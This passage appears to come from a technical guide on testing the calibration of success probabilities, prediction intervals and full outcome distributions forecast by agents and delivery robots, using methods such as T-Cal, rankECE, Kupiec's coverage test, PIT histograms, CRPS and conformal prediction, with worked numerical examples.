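For the agent's forecasts, about 95% of the simulated ECEs are below 0.065, and the real ECE is 0.20. If none of 1,000 simulated values reaches the real one, the tester should report a p-value below about 0.1% rather than zero. Gneiting and Resin use such resamples to draw consistency bands and to test the miscalibration part of a score.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues use the method partly because raw ECEs from different forecasters are not comparable. If a forecaster states 50% for a single task, the measured gap is 0.5 whether the task succeeds or fails, even if the forecast is calibrated. A forecaster who correctly states 0% or 100% gets a gap of zero. Resampling accounts for this difference in the gaps that calibrated forecasters get.

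P-values are not a sound basis for ranking forecasters, because they depend on the number of tasks as well as the size of the error. When Vaicenavicius and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits, their test fairly consistently flagged the versions with the best logarithmic scores as miscalibrated. To choose between two forecasters, the tester should compare their scores on the same tasks.

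### Removing the noise before testing

Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *T-Cal*, subtract the expected noise, which inflates the ECE, before they test. In a bin with m tasks, their statistic is

(average of Y − q)² − [sum of (Y − q)²] / m²

and the tester averages it over the bins, weighted by their share of the tasks. The subtraction leaves only products of errors from different tasks, which average zero if the forecasts are calibrated. For the agent's 90% forecasts, this gives 0.04 − 25/100², or 0.0375. For the 60% forecasts it gives 0.0372, so the overall value is about 0.037, compared with 0.040 before the correction. (This only illustrates the formula. T-Cal is meant for forecasts that rarely repeat, and its developers recommend classical tests for forecasters that use a few values.)

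Without the correction, noise can even make a miscalibrated forecaster look better than a perfect one. In one constructed case with 10,000 tasks, the miscalibrated forecaster's uncorrected statistic was lower on average. The true success rates were further from 50% than its forecasts, so the outcomes were less noisy, and this lowered the statistic more than the miscalibration raised it.

The best number of bins depends on how smoothly the gap between success rate and forecast changes with the forecast. If the slope of the gap is bounded, the number of bins should grow in proportion to n^0.4, where n is the number of tasks. This suggests about 15 bins for 1,000 tasks and 39 for 10,000. The smallest error the test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/n^0.4, so ten times as many tasks reduce it by a factor of about 2.5.

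Testers rarely know how smoothly the gap varies with the predicted chance of success. The adaptive version of T-Cal therefore repeats the test with 2 bins, 4 bins, 8 bins and so on, and rejects calibration if any of these tests does. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, it divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 1,000 tasks, the formula gives 18 tests, each with a false alarm rate of about 0.28%. The theoretical rejection thresholds are conservative, so Lee and colleagues recommend setting them by consistency resampling instead.

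With 2,000 to 10,000 tasks, the basic version of T-Cal missed miscalibration less often than older tests on simulated forecasts whose errors switched repeatedly between too high and too low. A test with a fixed number of bins and one based on the slope and intercept of the log odds both failed to catch fast switches, even with more data. Among image classifiers recalibrated by isotonic regression, one with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.62% failed the test and another with 1.13% passed, so a lower ECE doesn't guarantee a better test result.

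Chatterjee and Barber turn rankECE, which multiplies the errors of neighbouring forecasts, into a test with no bins. For large samples, they compute

z = √n × rankECE / √(average of q²(1 − q)²)

and reject if z exceeds 1.645. The test is one-sided because miscalibration raises the expected value of rankECE and never lowers it. The agent's rankECE of 0.038 gives a z of 2.9. This is significant but much weaker than the 7.0 from the total, because the test uses only products of neighbouring errors and doesn't assume that the errors all point the same way.

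Their second version guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 5% at any sample size. With v for the average of q(1 − q) × q′(1 − q′) over neighbouring forecasts q and q′, it rejects if rankECE exceeds

2√(v × ln 40 / n) + 2 ln 40 / (3n)

For the agent's forecasts, this limit is about 0.061, so the test misses a 20-point error on 200 tasks. With the same error, the expected rankECE would reach the limit at about 420 tasks. In Chatterjee and Barber's simulations, which started from 100 tasks, the large-sample version also kept false alarms to the intended rate. It detected miscalibration about as often as a kernel test, which compares every pair of forecasts and takes far longer to run.

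### How many tasks a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of rejecting forecasts that really are miscalibrated. Suppose the forecaster states q but the true success rate is s. For 80% power with a two-sided 5% test, the required number of independent tasks with that forecast is about

n = [(1.96√(q(1 − q)) + 0.842√(s(1 − s))) / (q − s)]²

The term with 1.96 sets how far the observed rate must be from q before the test rejects. The term with 0.842 leaves enough extra distance for 80% of samples to pass that point. For a stated 80%, the numbers are:

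| True success rate | Independent tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 137 |
| 75% | 528 |
| 78% | about 3,200 |
| 79% | about 12,700 |

Halving the error requires roughly four times as many tasks. If the record includes repeated runs of the same task, the tester must multiply the number of runs by the design effect. The 100 tasks to which the agent gave a 90% chance of success were plenty for detecting a true rate of 70%, but a test on them would have detected a true rate of 85% only about 40% of the time.

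These numbers apply to one forecast value. A tester who checks ten values separately at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm when all ten are calibrated. Testing each value at the 0.5% level keeps that chance below 5%, but detecting a true success rate of 70% then takes 228 tasks per value instead of 137, or 2,280 in all. If the forecasts are all too high by a similar amount, comparing the total number of predicted successes with the total number of actual successes takes far fewer tasks.

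Claims of very high reliability need the most data. Suppose a developer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a drone completes at least 99.9% of its flights. If the true rate were just 99.9%, the chance of n flights without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 2,995 flights. So supporting the claim takes about 3,000 flights without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. With 200 flights and no failures, the developer can claim only 98.5%. To have a good chance of passing, the drone must be much more reliable than the claim. At a true rate of 99.99%, it would complete 2,995 flights without a failure 74% of the time.

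Small errors are hard to detect when events are rare. *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* simulates car-insurance claims with true rates from 2% to 25% a year, and tests forecasts that are all too close to the average of 7.5%. In the mildest case, a driver with a true rate of 20% got a forecast of 18.75%, and a likelihood-ratio test based on isotonic regression detected the pattern in only about 60% of simulated samples of 50,000 drivers. In the strongest case, the same driver got a forecast of 16.25%, and the test detected the pattern reliably with more than 10,000 drivers.

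The simulated outcomes are claim counts rather than successes and failures, but the two behave similarly at such low rates. The mild errors averaged about 0.3 percentage points, so failing to detect them would matter only where an operator's threshold is close to the forecast failure rates.

The same simulations include a split test, which fits a recalibration curve to half of the data. It then computes how many times more probable the outcomes in the other half are under the curve than under the original forecasts. For calibrated forecasts this ratio has an expected value of 1, so it can exceed 20 at most 5% of the time. The tester averages the ratio over many random splits and rejects calibration if the average exceeds 20. This limit doesn't have to be simulated, and related ratios give tests that stay valid when results are monitored continuously. But the limit is so high that false alarms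 were about ten times rarer than intended, and the split test detected the mild errors even less often than the likelihood-ratio test.

### Why passing is weak evidence

A test with low power will miss most miscalibrated forecasters. Suppose an agent predicts an 80% chance of success on each of 20 tasks, but its true success rate is 70%. An exact two-sided test at the 5% level would reject its forecasts only about 11% of the time.

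Lee and colleagues agree that failing to reject calibration doesn't show that forecasts are calibrated, but suggest that people may use the forecasts as if they were calibrated until contrary evidence appears. That is reasonable only if the test had a good chance of finding errors large enough to matter. Otherwise, a developer could get approval for poor forecasts by running a small test. A report of a passed test should therefore state the smallest error that the test had an 80% chance of detecting.

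Very large samples cause the opposite problem, because they make even tiny gaps statistically significant. For a million tasks with a predicted 80% chance of success, an actual success rate of 79.9% gives a significant z of −2.5, though few operators would care about a difference of 0.1 percentage points. Lane notes that real data never match a theoretical distribution perfectly, so a large enough sample will always lead to rejecting the hypothesis that they match.

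### Testing against a tolerance

To show that forecasts are good enough, the tester can reverse the null hypothesis. The tester sets a tolerance, such as five percentage points, and assumes that the error is at least that large. The forecasts pass only if the data contradict this assumption. To check this, the tester computes a 90% confidence interval for the success rate and checks that all of it lies within the tolerance of the predicted rate. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided 5% tests, one for forecasts that are too high and one for forecasts that are too low.

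For a stated 80% and a tolerance of five points, the whole 90% confidence interval for the success rate must lie between 75% and 85%. If 80 of 100 tasks succeed, the interval runs from 73.4% to 86.6%, so the forecasts don't pass even though the observed rate is exactly 80%. If 440 of 550 succeed, the interval runs from 77.2% to 82.8% and the forecasts pass. About 550 tasks give a perfectly calibrated forecast an 80% chance of passing. A tolerance of two points would require about 3,400 tasks for the same chance. If only overconfidence matters, a one-sided test with a five-point tolerance needs about 400.

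The tolerance should come from the operator's decisions. An operator who requires at least a 75% chance of success, for instance, can tolerate an 80% forecast that is up to five points too high. If the forecaster uses several probabilities, the tester can require each one to pass. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because additional probabilities only make it harder to pass overall.

Testing forecasts that rarely repeat takes much more data. The tester could put an upper confidence limit on rankECE and compare it with the square of the tolerance, which for five points is 0.0025. By a rough calculation with the normal approximation, getting the limit below that takes about 15,000 tasks even if the estimate is exactly zero. The error bound that Chatterjee and Barber prove for any sample size would require about 1.5 million. In either case, the tester must also assume that the gap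 between success rate and forecast doesn't swing up and down too often, since rankECE can understate the squared ECE when it does.

T-Cal has a version whose null hypothesis allows a small error. Rejecting that hypothesis shows that the error is larger than allowed, but passing the test doesn't show that the error is small. The allowed error also shrinks as the sample grows, so an operator can't set it as a fixed tolerance.

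### Calibration without knowledge

Even convincing evidence of calibration doesn't show that the forecaster understands the process it forecasts. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can be calibrated in the long run on any sequence of outcomes. The forecaster only has to see each outcome before making the next forecast and choose some forecasts at random.

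Foster published a simpler method in 1999, which works roughly like this. The forecaster states only multiples of 10% and records how many tasks succeed at each value. Suppose that 60 of the 100 tasks given a 50% chance have succeeded, and 50 of the 100 given a 60% chance. The 50% forecasts have then had 10 more successes than predicted, and the 60% forecasts 10 fewer. For the next task, the forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between 50% and 60%.

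If the task succeeds, a 50% forecast adds 0.5 to the surplus, while a 60% forecast takes 0.4 off the shortfall. If it fails, the 50% forecast takes 0.5 off the surplus, while the 60% forecast adds 0.6 to the shortfall. When the two errors are equal, the forecaster picks each value half the time, so the expected total error rises by only 0.05 whether the task succeeds or fails. When they differ, the forecaster picks the value with the smaller error more often. Over many tasks, the average error stays within about the spacing of the forecast values, so finer spacing makes it smaller.

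The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring values, unless some value already has a perfect record. Forecasts of 0% can't have too few successes and forecasts of 100% can't have too many, so somewhere between them a surplus of successes must change to a shortfall. The method works only if the outcome doesn't depend on the coin toss. An opponent who saw each forecast first could defeat it by making tasks fail when the forecast was 50% or more and succeed otherwise.

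A tester can block this strategy by collecting all the forecasts before revealing any outcomes. The tester can also compare the forecasts with a simple baseline under a proper scoring rule. Foster's method uses no information about the task, so its forecasts can distinguish an easy delivery from a hard one only through patterns in past outcomes.

Economists have asked more generally whether any test or contract can separate people who know the true probabilities from people who don't. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) reviews this work and restates a 2007 negative result by Wojciech Olszewski and Alvaro Sandroni. If an expert's only advantage is knowledge held from the start, any contract that every expert would accept, whatever they believe, is also acceptable to every uninformed person.

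Some researchers have responded by limiting what the experts may claim. Olszewski and Sandroni showed in 2009 that a test can work if the tester allows only certain theories of the process and the true theory is one of them. Moshe Babaioff and colleagues found in 2011 that a contract can work if the average of the possible outcome distributions is not one of them. For example, if a task's chance of success must be either 25% or 75%, an uninformed person who thinks both equally likely forecasts 50%, which no informed expert would state.

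Whitmeyer and Zhang instead define an expert as someone who can find things out. In an example based on theirs, a task has either a 75% or a 25% chance of success. The contract pays $45. Whoever accepts it must say whether success or failure is less likely, and pay $100 if that outcome occurs. An uninformed person who thinks the two chances are equally likely expects to pay the penalty half the time and lose $5 on average, so they refuse. An expert with the same belief can spend $5 on a pilot study that identifies the right chance 75% of the time. Following the study reduces the risk of paying the penalty to 37.5%, which leaves an average profit of $2.50 after the cost of the study.

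The contract doesn't deter every uninformed person. Someone uninformed who is certain that the chance of success is 75% expects a $20 profit and accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract acceptable to every expert can make all uninformed people refuse. Their positive result also requires the tester to know roughly how much an expert can learn and what the learning costs.

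## Checking prediction intervals and full outcome distributions

An operator planning a day's deliveries needs to know each one's likely completion time, battery use and final position as well as its chance of success. The rollouts used to estimate the chance of success can also forecast these outcomes. Acharya and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a robot arm pushing a ball from one starting position. The runs gave distributions for four outcomes, including the ball's top speed and the time it took to reach the target. One forecast was an 83% chance of reaching the target within 15 seconds.

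A tester can treat that forecast as a success probability and check it with the methods for two outcomes. But a distribution of times contains a forecast for every deadline, and checking the whole distribution requires some additional tools.

### Counting the misses

A 90% prediction interval is a range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time. With 1,000 rollouts, it usually runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the simulated times, leaving out the 50 fastest and the 50 slowest. Coverage is the fraction of outcomes that fall inside their intervals.

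Suppose a robot states 90% intervals for 200 independent trips, and 168 of the actual times fall inside. The coverage is 84%, and there are 32 misses where calibrated intervals would average 20. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the usual test, which banks apply to forecasts of their losses. It compares how probable the record is under the observed rates and under the stated ones:

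LR = 2 × [32 × ln(0.16 / 0.10) + 168 × ln(0.84 / 0.90)] = 6.9

For calibrated intervals, this likelihood ratio exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so the test rejects the robot's intervals. They would have passed with anywhere from 13 to 28 misses. Detecting smaller shortfalls takes far more data. Reaching 80% power takes about 220 trips if the true coverage is 84%, and about 1,860 if it is 88%.

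The tester should also count early and late misses separately. Sixteen early and sixteen late arrivals would mean that the intervals are too narrow. Two early and thirty late would mean that the predicted arrival times are too early, so shifting the intervals later would be better than widening them.

### Misses that come together

Intervals can have the right number of misses and still fail when it matters. Suppose another robot has exactly 20 misses in 200 trips, so its LR is zero. Its 199 pairs of consecutive trips look like this:

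| Previous trip | Next trip inside | Next trip missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 167 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Missed | 12 | 8 | 40% |

After a miss, the next interval also misses 40% of the time. *Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) sets out a framework for detecting such patterns. Its independence test calculates the probability of the record using two miss rates, one after misses and one after hits, and divides it by the probability using a single rate of 20 in 199. Twice the natural logarithm of that ratio is 14.9 here, which is above the cutoff, again 3.84. A joint test checks the miss rate and independence together, with a cutoff of 5.99.

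Clustered misses suggest that the forecasts leave out something that persists from trip to trip, such as a storm or a worn wheel. But Christoffersen's test checks only whether the chance of a miss depends on the trip just before. If every second trip in a storm is a miss, few misses directly follow another, and the test can fail to detect the pattern. Pajhede (2015), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, notes that the test had low power in realistic simulations of financial returns, and extends it to check whether the chance of a miss depends on whether any of the last k forecasts missed, with k set to 5, 10 or 20. He also recommends simulating the test's cutoffs, because the standard ones can give the wrong rate of false alarms.

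### The probability integral transform

Coverage at 90% uses only two points of each forecast. The probability integral transform (PIT) uses the whole distribution. It is the forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome, or the chance the forecast gave to a result no larger than the one that occurred. Here are three trips with normal (bell-shaped) forecasts:

| Forecast mean and standard deviation | Actual time | Distance from the mean | PIT |
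|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 4 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.5 standard deviations above | 0.93 |
| 35 and 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.5 standard deviations below | 0.31 |
| 12 and 2 minutes | 12 minutes | None | 0.50 |

The PIT puts different forecasts on one scale. If the forecasts are calibrated, 10% of outcomes fall below the forecast's 10th percentile, 20% below its 20th, and so on, so the PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester plots these values in a histogram and checks its shape. The table gives the expected counts for 1,000 trips with normally distributed forecasts. In the "too narrow" row, the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast's. In the "too wide" row, it is two thirds of the forecast's. In the last row, trips take on average half a standard deviation longer than forecast.

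| Forecasts | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | Flat |
| Too narrow | 287 | 146 | 134 | 146 | 287 | U |
| Too wide | 103 | 249 | 296 | 249 | 103 | Hump |
| Too short | 90 | 136 | 177 | 231 | 366 | Upward slope |

PIT values also contain the coverage at every level. The 90% interval contains the outcome exactly when the PIT lies between 0.05 and 0.95. More generally, if u is the PIT, |2u − 1| is the level of the narrowest central interval that contains the outcome. For the 26-minute trip it is 0.87, so the 87% interval just reaches the actual time. Valentin (2026), in *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, uses these folded values to test all levels together with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The forecasts fail if coverage at any level differs from that level by more than

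√(ln 40 / (2n))

which is 9.6 percentage points for n = 200 trips. Valentin reports that this finds errors in spread more often than testing nine levels separately with a correction for multiple tests. It is still weaker than one well-chosen test. If times are normal and vary 17% more than forecast, the 90% intervals cover 84% of outcomes, and the largest gap at any level is about eight points. A sample that matched those rates would fail Kupiec's test at 90% and pass the joint test. An operator who relies on 90% intervals should therefore name that level in advance and test it alone.

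For safety, Valentin suggests a one-sided version that rejects only when coverage is too low. He compared two tests on a year of temperature forecasts from a simple model. The two-sided test on the unfolded PIT rejected the forecasts because they were slightly biased, while the one-sided test on the folded values passed them with a tolerance of two points. The folded test misses only small biases, although Valentin calls it effectively blind to bias. With normal forecasts, an error of 0.2 standard deviations in the mean lowers the coverage of 90% intervals to 89%, but an error of one standard deviation lowers it to 74%, which the test would soon detect.

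### What a flat histogram can hide

A flat PIT histogram is a weaker result than full calibration. Gneiting and Resin prove this with an example, restated here in terms of delivery times. A robot uses three forecasts equally often. Each gives the chances of arriving in 0–10, 10–20 and 20–30 minutes, with every time within a window equally likely.

| Forecast | What happens |
|---|---|
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 50%, 10%, 40% |
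| 25%, 50%, 25% | 10%, 80%, 10% |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 40%, 10%, 50% |

The PIT is perfectly uniform over all trips, and each window's average forecast matches its overall frequency of one third. But when the robot gives the middle window a 50% chance, it arrives in that window 80% of the time. A PIT histogram of only those trips would show a hump, so testers should also plot the PIT separately for groups of similar forecasts.

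Calibrated forecasts can also be uninformative. When the outcome is success or failure, an example is a forecast that always gives the base rate. When the forecast is a full distribution, checking that PIT values are uniform does not penalize needlessly wide forecasts, so *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) recommends also using a proper scoring rule.

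### Counts, rollouts and time limits

The PIT needs an adjustment when the outcome can take only a few values. Suppose an agent gives a 50% chance of needing no retries, 30% of needing one, and 20% of needing more. The cumulative probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, so the plain PIT could take only those three values and could never be uniform. The randomised PIT spreads each outcome over its own range:

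PIT = F(below y) + U × [F(y) − F(below y)]

Here F(y) is the forecast chance of a result no larger than y, F(below y) is the chance of a smaller result, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. If the agent needs one retry, the PIT is a random number between 0.5 and 0.8. Gneiting and Resin note that with only two possible outcomes, a uniform randomised PIT is equivalent to ordinary calibration.

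When a forecast is a set of rollouts, the tester can replace the PIT histogram with a simpler equivalent from weather forecasting, the rank histogram. With 19 rollouts per trip, the tester sorts the 19 simulated times and the real one together and records the real time's position. If the forecasts are calibrated, the real trip behaves like a twentieth rollout, so all 20 positions are equally likely. The real time then comes first or last in 10% of cases, which makes the range from the fastest to the slowest rollout a 90% interval. The histogram's shapes mean the same as they do for the PIT. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023), in *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, break ties at random, which matters for counts and for times rounded to the minute.

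Runs that reach a time limit need the same treatment. Suppose the limit is 30 minutes and the forecast gives a 12% chance of taking longer. If the forecasts are accurate, about 12 of 100 such runs will be unfinished at the limit. Dropping them leaves no PIT values above 0.88 and makes the forecasts wrongly look too long. Recording them as exactly 30 minutes puts a spike at 0.88. Treating "not finished by 30 minutes" as one outcome and drawing its PIT at random between 0.88 and 1 avoids both problems. In a rank histogram, if the real run and 3 of the 19 rollouts reach the limit, the real run gets a random position from 17 to 20.

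This check can't show whether the forecast is right about times beyond the limit. It also assumes that the limit was set in advance. If someone stops the runs that are going badly, the stopping time carries information about the outcome, and the PIT values may not be uniform even if the forecasts are calibrated. Crashes are best checked separately. The tester can first check the predicted probability of a crash, then the predicted distribution of times for trips without one.

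### How many bins

The number of bins in a PIT histogram affects what a test can find. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives a formula for the largest number that still leaves enough power. The calibration error ε here is the sum, over all bins, of the absolute difference between the share of PIT values in the bin and the share expected. (This differs from the ECE for success forecasts, although Kipnis uses the same name.) For the forecasts that were too narrow, the five bins in the table give an error of 0.35. The total risk R is the chance of a false alarm plus the chance of missing an error of size ε. For n independent observations,

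maximum number of bins = n²ε⁴ / (8z²), rounded down

where z is the point that a standard normal variable stays below with probability 1 − R/2. For a total risk of 0.1, z is 1.645.

Kipnis's example has 5,000 observations and an error of 0.1273, which gives a maximum of 303 bins. The PIT density rises and falls 50 times between 0 and 1. With 50 equal bins, each bin contains one full rise and fall, which cancel out, so the histogram looks flat. With far more than 303 bins, each holds so few values that noise hides the pattern.

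With 200 observations and the same error and risk, the formula gives 0.49, which rounds down to zero bins. Even one bin would be useless, since it would always contain every observation. The formula requires about 410 observations for two bins and about 910 for ten. These figures are rough because the theory is for large numbers of bins, but 200 trips are clearly too few to rule out every pattern of that size.

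Two hundred observations are enough to detect larger errors. For an error of 0.35, the formula allows 27 bins. A test for one kind of error also needs less data than a test for any pattern of error. For example, the average PIT of 200 calibrated forecasts should be 0.5 with a standard error of 0.02, while the forecasts in the "too short" row would average about 0.64.

Large data sets can support fine histograms. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) uses 1,000 bins with about 16 values in each. By Kipnis's formula, that is enough to detect an error of about 0.10 at a total risk of 0.1 if the values are independent. Measurements of sunlight taken close together usually aren't independent, so the smallest detectable error is probably larger.

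### Scoring a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to numerical outcomes. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* defines it as

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[y ≤ x])² dx

where F(x) is the forecast chance of finishing by time x, and 1[y ≤ x] equals 1 if the robot had finished by then and 0 if it had not. At any one deadline x, the squared term is the Brier score for the forecast "finished by x". The CRPS adds up these Brier scores over all possible deadlines. It is therefore proper, like the Brier score.

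Suppose three rollouts take 10, 14 and 18 minutes, and the real trip takes 16.

| Deadline | Forecast chance of finishing by then | Finished? | Brier score | Minutes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 14 minutes | 1/3 | No | 1/9 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 14 to 16 minutes | 2/3 | No | 4/9 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 16 to 18 minutes | 2/3 | Yes | 1/9 | 2 | 0.22 |

Deadlines before 10 minutes and after 18 add nothing to the score, because the forecast is certain and correct there. The CRPS is 1.56 minutes. A single predicted time of 14 minutes would have scored 2 minutes, because the CRPS of a forecast with no spread equals its absolute error. If a time limit cuts off some runs, the tester can stop adding at the limit, since the outcome for every earlier deadline is known.

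*Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) gives an equivalent formula that works directly on rollouts:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. In the example, a rollout differs from the real time by 3.33 minutes on average, and two draws differ from each other by 3.56 minutes on average. Subtracting half of the second average from the first again gives 1.56, using unrounded values. The logarithmic score would need a probability density, which rollouts don't provide without further assumptions.

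The CRPS can distinguish between calibrated forecasts that have the same PIT distribution. Suppose typical trip times vary between addresses with a standard deviation of one minute, and trips to the same address also vary with a standard deviation of one minute, with both distributions normal. A forecaster that knows the address and one that always states the overall distribution both have uniform PIT values, but their expected CRPS values are 0.56 and 0.80 minutes, respectively. All these checks use only the stated distribution, so they can't show whether a wide forecast reflects randomness in the task or the forecaster's ignorance.

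For several outcomes together, such as the two coordinates of a final position, the energy score replaces the absolute differences with straight-line distances:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

With one variable, the energy score equals the CRPS. With more, it equals, up to a constant factor, the average CRPS over all one-dimensional projections of the outcome, as *Multivariate Uncertainty Quantification with Tomographic Quantile Forests* (2025) explains. Variables in different units, such as minutes and watt-hours, need a common scale first, or the one with the larger numbers will dominate the score.

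### Errors in how outcomes move together

A forecaster can be calibrated for every variable separately and still be wrong about their combination. Suppose a trip has two legs, and the time for each varies normally with a standard deviation of three minutes. The forecast gives the correct distribution for each leg but treats the legs as independent. Traffic slows both, so their times have a correlation of 0.8. The PIT histogram for each leg is flat, but the forecast standard deviation of the total time is 4.2 minutes and the true one is 5.7, so 90% intervals for the total cover only 78% of trips. With ten such legs, the intervals would cover 43%.

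The energy score barely changes when a forecast ignores the correlation. For the two legs, the expected score rises from 2.53 to 2.60 minutes, or about 3%. *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) reports that earlier studies made the same criticism. One alternative in *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) is the variogram score, which uses the differences between pairs of variables and so depends more directly on how they move together.

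A simpler remedy is to check the combined quantity that matters. Allen and colleagues show that a tester can choose almost any function that turns a trajectory into one number, such as a delivery's total time or lowest battery level, apply it to the real run and to each rollout, and plot a rank histogram. They also propose three general functions: the average of the values along the trajectory, their variance, and a measure of how closely neighbouring values agree. In simulations with ten variables, 20 simulated outcomes per forecast and 10,000 forecasts, the agreement measure distinguished correlations that were too weak from those that were too strong, and errors in the mean did not affect it.

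One older ranking function works badly when there are many variables. It ranks a trajectory by how many others lie below it in every variable. Hardly any trajectory lies below another in all of them, so nearly all the trajectories tie. Breaking the ties at random then gives a flat histogram however bad the forecasts are.

If the errors to the east and to the north are independent, calibrated 90% intervals for the two coordinates of a final position both contain the true value only 81% of the time. When the forecast is normal in both directions, Valentin instead uses an ellipse based on the squared distance from the forecast mean, adjusted for the forecast variances and correlation. In two dimensions, this squared distance should be at most 4.6 in 90% of cases. If both standard deviations are one metre and the errors are uncorrelated, the region is a circle with a radius of 2.1 metres. When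 the forecast is a set of simulated positions, Valentin projects them and the real outcome onto random directions and checks the coverage along each one.

### Average coverage and coverage in the rain

Suppose a robot's 90% intervals contain 180 of 200 trip times. The coverage is exactly 90%, but it differs with the weather:

| Weather | Trips | Inside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 180 | 168 | 93% |
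| Rain | 20 | 12 | 60% |

Average (or marginal) coverage is measured over all trips, while conditional coverage is measured over trips of a particular kind. Kupiec's LR is zero for the whole record but 12.4 for the rainy trips, so the 20 rainy trips are enough to show that the intervals are too narrow in rain. If rainy days come in spells, Christoffersen's test may also detect the problem without weather data.

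The tester should choose the groups before seeing the results, using only facts available when the robot makes the forecast. Valentin recommends also grouping trips by the width of the forecast, because intervals can be too narrow where the system's stated certainty is high and too wide elsewhere, and these errors can cancel in the overall result. *CRPS-Optimal Binning for Univariate Conformal Regression* (2026) gives an example of uneven coverage in simulated data divided into six regions. Coverage is close to the target in five of them but too low in the leftmost, where the PIT histogram is U-shaped.

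### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction is a way of building intervals with guaranteed average coverage, however poor the underlying forecasts are. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the split version. For 90% intervals, it works as follows:

1. Fit any model that predicts trip times on one set of trips.
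2. Use the model to predict the times of 99 other trips, and record the absolute error of each prediction.
3. Sort the errors and take the 90th smallest, say six minutes.
4. For each new trip, state the predicted time plus or minus six minutes.

The proof depends on where the new trip's error ranks among all 100 errors. If the new trip is just like the 99, every rank is equally likely. At the 90 lowest ranks, the error is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99, so the interval contains the actual time. With fewer than nine trips in step 2, no error is large enough to use, so the interval has to be infinite.

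The argument requires the trips to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 trips would have been equally probable. Independent trips from one stable process meet this condition. A software update, a new district or the start of winter can break it. An operator can't assume the condition will hold in use, so conformal intervals still need coverage tests on new trips.

The 90% is also an average over the different sets of trips that could have been used in step 2. With 99 trips in each set, the long-run coverage of the resulting intervals varies between sets with a standard deviation of about three percentage points. The 90% is an average over all new trips too. The method above gives every trip the same six-minute margin, which could easily produce 93% coverage in dry weather and 60% in rain.

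Ideally, the guarantee would hold for each trip given everything known about it. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Vladimir Vovk in 2012 and by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, that rules this out in practice. Suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage for almost every exact set of conditions, whatever process generates the data. If the conditions include continuous measurements, so that no exact combination has a positive chance of recurring, the method's intervals have infinite expected length.

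Past trips can't rule out a very different travel time under conditions that have never occurred before, unless we assume that similar conditions lead to similar times. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a method that guarantees 90% coverage under any given conditions without this assumption must include every conceivable time in its interval with a probability of at least 90%. A useless method can meet the same guarantee by answering "any time at all" on a random 90% of trips and giving an empty interval on the rest.

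Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker guarantee, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of trips. Ordinary 99% intervals meet it. They miss on 1% of all trips, so even if all those misses fall in one group with 10% of the trips, that group's miss rate is 10%. But 99% intervals can be very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method that guarantees this coverage for every group of that size can do essentially better.

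*Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) presents a method with exact coverage for any finite list of groups chosen in advance, including overlapping ones such as "rain" and "long trips". The groups still need enough data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a related method whose bound on the coverage error within groups is inversely proportional to the square root of the average number of samples per group, so halving the bound takes four times as many trips. For the delivery robot, the simplest version is to repeat steps 2 to 4 with rainy trips only, which would give rainy days a wider margin and their own 90% guarantee.

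## Why the random part of a forecast is hard to check alone, and what repeated runs reveal

PIT histograms, coverage tests and scores assess a forecast's total uncertainty. They don't show how much of it is aleatoric (randomness in the task) and how much is epistemic (the forecaster's ignorance). No test can measure that split from only one outcome per task without further assumptions.

### Two worlds with the same record

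Suppose an agent predicts a 50% chance of success on every task in a large pool. In one case, every attempt at a task has a 50% chance of success, so repeating the task could give a different result. In another case, half of the tasks always succeed and half always fail, but the agent can't tell which are which. A tester draws 100 tasks at random and runs each once.

In both worlds, each task drawn has a 50% chance of success, independently of the others. Any particular list of 100 results is therefore equally likely in either world, and no statistic computed from the forecasts and results can distinguish the two. The forecasts are calibrated in both worlds, with a Brier score of 0.25. But the variance of 0.25 is entirely aleatoric in the first world and entirely epistemic in the second.

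Suppose a system completes 50% of its tasks, and an operator can retry each failed task once. If every attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, retrying raises the share of completed tasks to 75%, and a better forecaster would not help. If the system always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the other half, retrying adds nothing, but a better forecaster could learn which tasks to decline.

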